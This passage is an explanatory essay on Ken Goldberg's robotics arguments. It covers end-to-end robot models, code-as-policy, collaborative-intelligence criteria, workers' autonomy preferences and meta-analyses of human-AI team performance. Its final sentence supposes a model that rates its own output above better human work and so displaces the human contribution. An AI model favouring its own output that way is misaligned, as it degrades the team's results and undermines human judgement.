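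Having a robot wait a minute for human help suits work that can pause, such as sorting, but not surgery in which the robot has just cut a blood vessel.

Some of Goldberg's reasons have nothing to do with dexterity. He told The Robot Report that the one thing a computer can't say to a stranded airline passenger is "I know how you feel", and asked whether anyone would want a robot to tell them they had cancer. These reasons apply much more to customer service and medicine than to warehouses.

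### The case for end-to-end models

Many roboticists, particularly younger ones, think that data will be enough for robots, without the old methods. Goldberg associates this view with "The Bitter Lesson", an essay that the computer scientist Rich Sutton published in March 2019, two months after Goldberg's own. In Goldberg's summary, data and end-to-end models have overtaken all the best analytical work in AI. In 2025, *Science Robotics* published a debate titled "Data will solve robotics and automation: True or False?", with contributors from MIT, Georgia Tech and elsewhere. Goldberg told The Robot Report that the field was in the middle of a paradigm shift and split into two camps.

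Goldberg concedes in the 2025 text that end-to-end models will eventually surpass GOFE and that general-purpose robots will be common one day. In the 2026 talk he again said that he knew this would happen but not when. His firmest prediction, from September 2025, is that humanoids able to perform surgery or serve as butlers will not arrive in two years, five years "or even 10 years".

Companies that collect human demonstrations can't easily cite Sutton in their support. According to Harvey's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* (2026), Sutton argued in August 2026 that AI's next leap would come from agents that keep learning, not from more human-made data. A robot that improves as it works is close to that idea and to Goldberg's flywheel.

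General-purpose models have improved quickly since Goldberg made his prediction. Ai and colleagues reported that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks from its training data, and 60 to 80 per cent of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. It folded shirts successfully in 80 per cent of attempts on a large two-armed robot for which they had no laundry data. Ten expert teleoperators, who had also never folded a shirt with that robot, succeeded in 80.6 per cent. This is an impressive result with soft material, but the teleoperators were working through an unfamiliar machine, and someone folding a shirt by hand would hardly ever fail.

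Longer tasks still needed a person at first. Asking π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer didn't work, so someone talked it through the job with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a second model on those instructions so it could provide them instead, and the robot did about as well without the person.

Generalist's GEN-1, from April 2026, reached 99 per cent success on several simple tasks after about an hour of robot data for each. It folded 200 boxes in a row without help, at about 12 seconds a box. But a robot that folded boxes at that speed with 99 per cent success would still fail about three times an hour, the same rate as in the example of one person and 20 robots. Generalist also says that not every task it tried reached 99 per cent. According to the company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, its next model succeeded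 at short new tasks 59 per cent of the time after a single demonstration, and 83 per cent after training on five minutes of data.

Performance across a wide range of tasks remains much lower. On 1 December 2026, the best model on the main leaderboard of RoboDojo, a simulated test, had an average success rate of about 36 per cent, according to 环球网's Chinese news report *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). Commercial use is also at an early stage. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) opened the company's models to outside developers that October and showed one running a wheel loader at a commercial site with nobody in the cab. It also warned that real-world applications "are not easy". Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026) reported that the company was discussing a valuation of about 20 billion dollars later that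 month.

### Letting language models write the program

Goldberg's latest proposal tries to unite the two camps. In this approach, called "code as policy", a language model writes an ordinary program for the robot, and the program uses the tools of traditional engineering. The idea is several years old, but he told Scallan that his student Max Fu had renewed his interest in it in late 2025, when language models had become very good at writing code.

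*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which Goldberg co-wrote, tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and passing an object between two arms. Seven of the researchers wrote programs using the same basic functions as the models, and debugged them until they succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time on average. No model matched that rate in one attempt. The models did better when they could use ready-made functions that people had designed for larger steps, so part of their success depended on human design. The newest models tested dated from late 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

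Most models improved considerably when they could read their programs' error messages and try again. Raw camera images made their results worse, but written descriptions of what had changed in the scene improved them. The researchers combined such descriptions with a library of reusable functions and several models writing code in parallel. The resulting system came close to human reliability on several tasks without task-specific training.

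Other groups have taken up the approach. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) adapted 26 robot benchmarks so general-purpose coding agents could attempt them. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) addresses the slowness of having a large model decide every small movement. Its agents choose among complete motions instead and rewrite their own tools after failures.

This would still use old-fashioned engineering, but people might do much less of it. Fu and colleagues describe the aim as using coding agents "to replace the human engineer". In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, the person says what they want and comments on the results, and the agent writes and revises the code.

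## How has the essay been received, and do people and machines do better together?

Published discussion of the 2019 essay is hard to find, although a full citation search might turn some up. Discussion of Goldberg's 2015 review in *Nature* is easier to find. Dégallier-Rochat, Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues (2022), in *Human augmentation, not replacement*, cite it in passing when they compare the fear of losing jobs to machines with the fear of immigrants that political rhetoric has kept alive. Their own argument is close to Goldberg's, but it concerns the quality of people's jobs more than the results of their work. They distinguish choosing what to do from working out how to do it, and argue that technology empowers workers who keep the first choice and "mechanises" workers who lose it. If they are right, collaboration can be worth having even where it adds nothing to output. Goldberg's claim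 about multiplicity, however, is that mixed groups of people and machines get better results.

### What counts as collaborative intelligence?

Researchers use the term "collaborative intelligence" in several ways. *The collaborative mind*, a study of a robot that plays a block-building game with a person, describes it as depending on trust and on reading a partner's intentions. *A roadmap for improving data quality through standards for collaborative intelligence* defines it by results that neither people nor machines could achieve alone.

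The most systematic attempt to find real examples comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Schleiger, Mason and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, set three criteria. The person and the machine must have complementary strengths that improve the result, must work towards the same objective and merge their contributions in one product, and must respond to each other over time. They searched for documents from 2012 to 2021 and found 915 after removing duplicates. Only 19 met the criteria, and these described 16 systems. Thirteen of the systems were prototypes, and the only commercial product was a workstation with a robot arm from the German company Festo. Some other systems might have qualified if their makers had described them more fully.

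The criteria exclude single questions and answers, simple divisions of labour, and arrangements in which a person teaches a machine to do the task alone later. Most of Goldberg's examples therefore don't meet them, from the people who click on search results to the operators who help to train parcel-sorting robots by rescuing them. Even one of the 16 systems, HALS, is a doubtful case, because it starts with an untrained classifier that learns from a pathologist's labels and corrections as it helps them label cells in tissue images.

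The hardest thing to show is that people and machines achieve more together than either would alone. Schleiger and colleagues made this part of their definition in 2023. The abstract of the published version, *Collaborative Intelligence* (2024), requires only improved outcomes, which include job satisfaction, though the paper's selection rules still require a better result than either partner's. The evidence for individual systems is weaker than this standard requires. Seven pathologists using HALS did 91 per cent less manual work and produced slightly better data, but this compares the pair only with people working alone. Horror stories that Twitter users wrote with a bot called Shelley made readers more anxious than stories by the bot alone, but the comparison does not show whether they were better than stories by people alone.

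### How much autonomy do workers want robots to have?

For *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, Retzer and Niessen (2026) interviewed 20 German workers: ten in care, five in hospitality and five at an engineering firm that builds prototypes. None had relevant experience of working with robots, so the interviews record their expectations.

The researchers placed the answers on a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1, the person does everything without help. At level 5, the machine suggests an action and carries it out only with consent. At level 8, it acts by itself and reports only when asked, and at level 10, no person has any control.

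Workers in manufacturing and care disagreed widely about how much autonomy a robot should have in gathering information, analysing it and making decisions. One care worker wanted it to take an order, report back and wait for the next one. A worker in manufacturing said, "The more autonomous, the better." Workers agreed more about what should happen after a decision, where most favoured something like level 8. Care workers wanted the least autonomy overall. Some workers wanted to supervise the robot closely at first and relax this as they came to trust it.

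These workers mostly want to choose the job and then let the robot do it. That fits Dégallier-Rochat and colleagues' idea of empowerment and Goldberg's proposal that a surgeon stay in charge while a robot does the stitching. It fits less well with the closer partnership that many researchers have in mind. In *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025) call for a continuous flow of information in which robots make their internal state and next actions clear, whereas a robot at level 8 would not provide either without being asked.

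### Do teams beat their best member?

Researchers call it augmentation when a person working with AI does better than the same person alone. Synergy is a stricter standard, because the team has to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Goldberg was claiming synergy in 2015 when he said that the best decisions would come from people and machines together.

In October 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. MIT Sloan (2024) described it as the first large-scale meta-analysis of the question, meaning a study that pools the results of many experiments. It covered 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks as different as classifying images and writing code, it used Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

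$$g = \frac{\text{team's average score} - \text{comparison's average score}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

with a small correction for small samples. A positive $g$ means that the team did better.

The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They had AI agents find and screen the papers and extract the numbers, and designed the system to update itself as new experiments appear. Its results of 26 October 2026 show the same pattern, although they come from an almost entirely different set of papers.

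| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems tested | mostly not generative | generative only |
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes, 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes, 420 papers |
| Team against person alone | $g = 0.64$ | $g = 0.53$ |
| Team against the better of the two | $g = -0.23$ | $g = -0.35$ |

On average, both studies found augmentation but no synergy. If scores follow a bell curve, a $g$ of −0.35 puts the average team at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's scores.

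That figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams, since it picks the better performer after seeing the results. If person and machine were equal, chance would still put one ahead, and the higher of the two measured averages would be too high by about $e/\sqrt{\pi}$, where $e$ is the standard error of each average. With 50 results on each side, that is about 0.08 on the scale of $g$, far too little to explain −0.35. The AI agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

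Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that in the 2024 data, teams outperformed both people and AI working alone when people were better than the AI at the task ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). According to MIT Sloan, teams were also more likely to succeed at creating content than at making decisions.

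In the 2026 data, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This supports Goldberg's idea of machines taking over drudgery more than it supports his argument from diversity. It also raises a problem for the CSIRO criteria, which exclude simple divisions of labour. But the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis to test.

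People and AI achieve synergy much more easily when nobody has to decide whose answer to trust. In Zöller and colleagues' diagnosis study, for example, a formula combined the answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that adding one AI model to a group of people noticeably improved the diagnoses, as did adding a person to a group of models.

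### How a team can do worse than the machine alone

Suppose that an AI system answers a share $a$ of questions correctly and a person has the final say. The person corrects a share $c$ of its mistakes but overrules a share $o$ of its right answers. The team's accuracy is then

$$a(1-o) + (1-a)\,c$$

which is higher than $a$ only if

$$\frac{c}{o} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

*When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes a task from the 2024 meta-analysis in which the AI detected fake reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, and giving people the final decision made the results worse. To improve on 73 per cent, the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person corrects must be more than 2.7 times the share of its right answers that they overrule. At 95 per cent accuracy, the ratio must be more than 19, because the AI makes fewer mistakes to correct and gives more right answers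 that a person could overrule.

If a person accepted every answer the machine gave, the team would be exactly as accurate as the machine, so in this model a team can do worse than the machine only if the person overrules it too often. Accepting too many answers matters when the person is more accurate than the machine, because they then replace their own right answers with the machine's wrong ones.

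Clark's explanation is that people who do a task badly also supervise it badly, because they can't tell which of the machine's answers are wrong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that people and AI may rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. A scientist who shares a mistaken assumption with the machine has no reason to question answers based on it.

People may also have had too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical experiment, participants answered about 30 questions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback,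 teams did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone ($g = -0.31$). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive ($g = 0.30$), but it came from 24 effect sizes and was too uncertain to rule out zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain this result.

This is a fair criticism of the experiments, since most people at work use the same tools for months and sometimes find out when they were wrong. But learning doesn't always produce synergy. In three experiments with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to defer to a better-performing AI when they had useful signals to learn from. Deferring can bring a team up to the AI's level, but to do better than the AI, people also have to recognise its mistakes.

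Most of this evidence concerns decisions, writing and other mental work. A person who frees a stuck robot is better than the robot at that moment, and teams gained in that situation in the 2024 data. The same data suggest that the gain could turn into a loss if people kept intervening after the robots became better than they were.

### Creativity and other human strengths

Goldberg expected people to stay ahead of machines in several abilities besides dexterity. In Nautilus' *Robots Can't Dance* (2015), Goldberg, who had built a painting robot as a doctoral student, was asked whether a robot could be creative. He said that smart machines can enhance human creativity but that algorithms cannot model some of the quirks of being human. In the 2020 interview with Rotman Management, he called people "far superior to machines in terms of general intelligence and dexterity" and described empathy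 as uniquely human because it requires putting oneself in someone else's position.

The essay's passage on general intelligence has held up least well. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2026, AI alone clearly outperformed people alone on decision tasks, and the two did about equally well on creation tasks.

The result for creation tasks suggests that AI can often match people at creativity, if that means producing new and useful work, though an average over many experiments doesn't show how AI compares with the most original people. No score could show whether AI is creative if creativity means expressing something unique to human life. Nor could a score show whether AI has empathy as Goldberg defined it, because testing what a machine produces can't show whether it feels anything.

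People and machines that score equally may still do better together if they have different strengths. But a machine that contributes its own ideas doesn't fit Licklider's proposed division of work, in which people framed the hypotheses and computers did the routine work. The team then has to choose between human and machine ideas. If a model rated its own output above better work by people, a team that let it make the final choice would lose the human contribution, just as a person with the final say can reject the machine's right answers.
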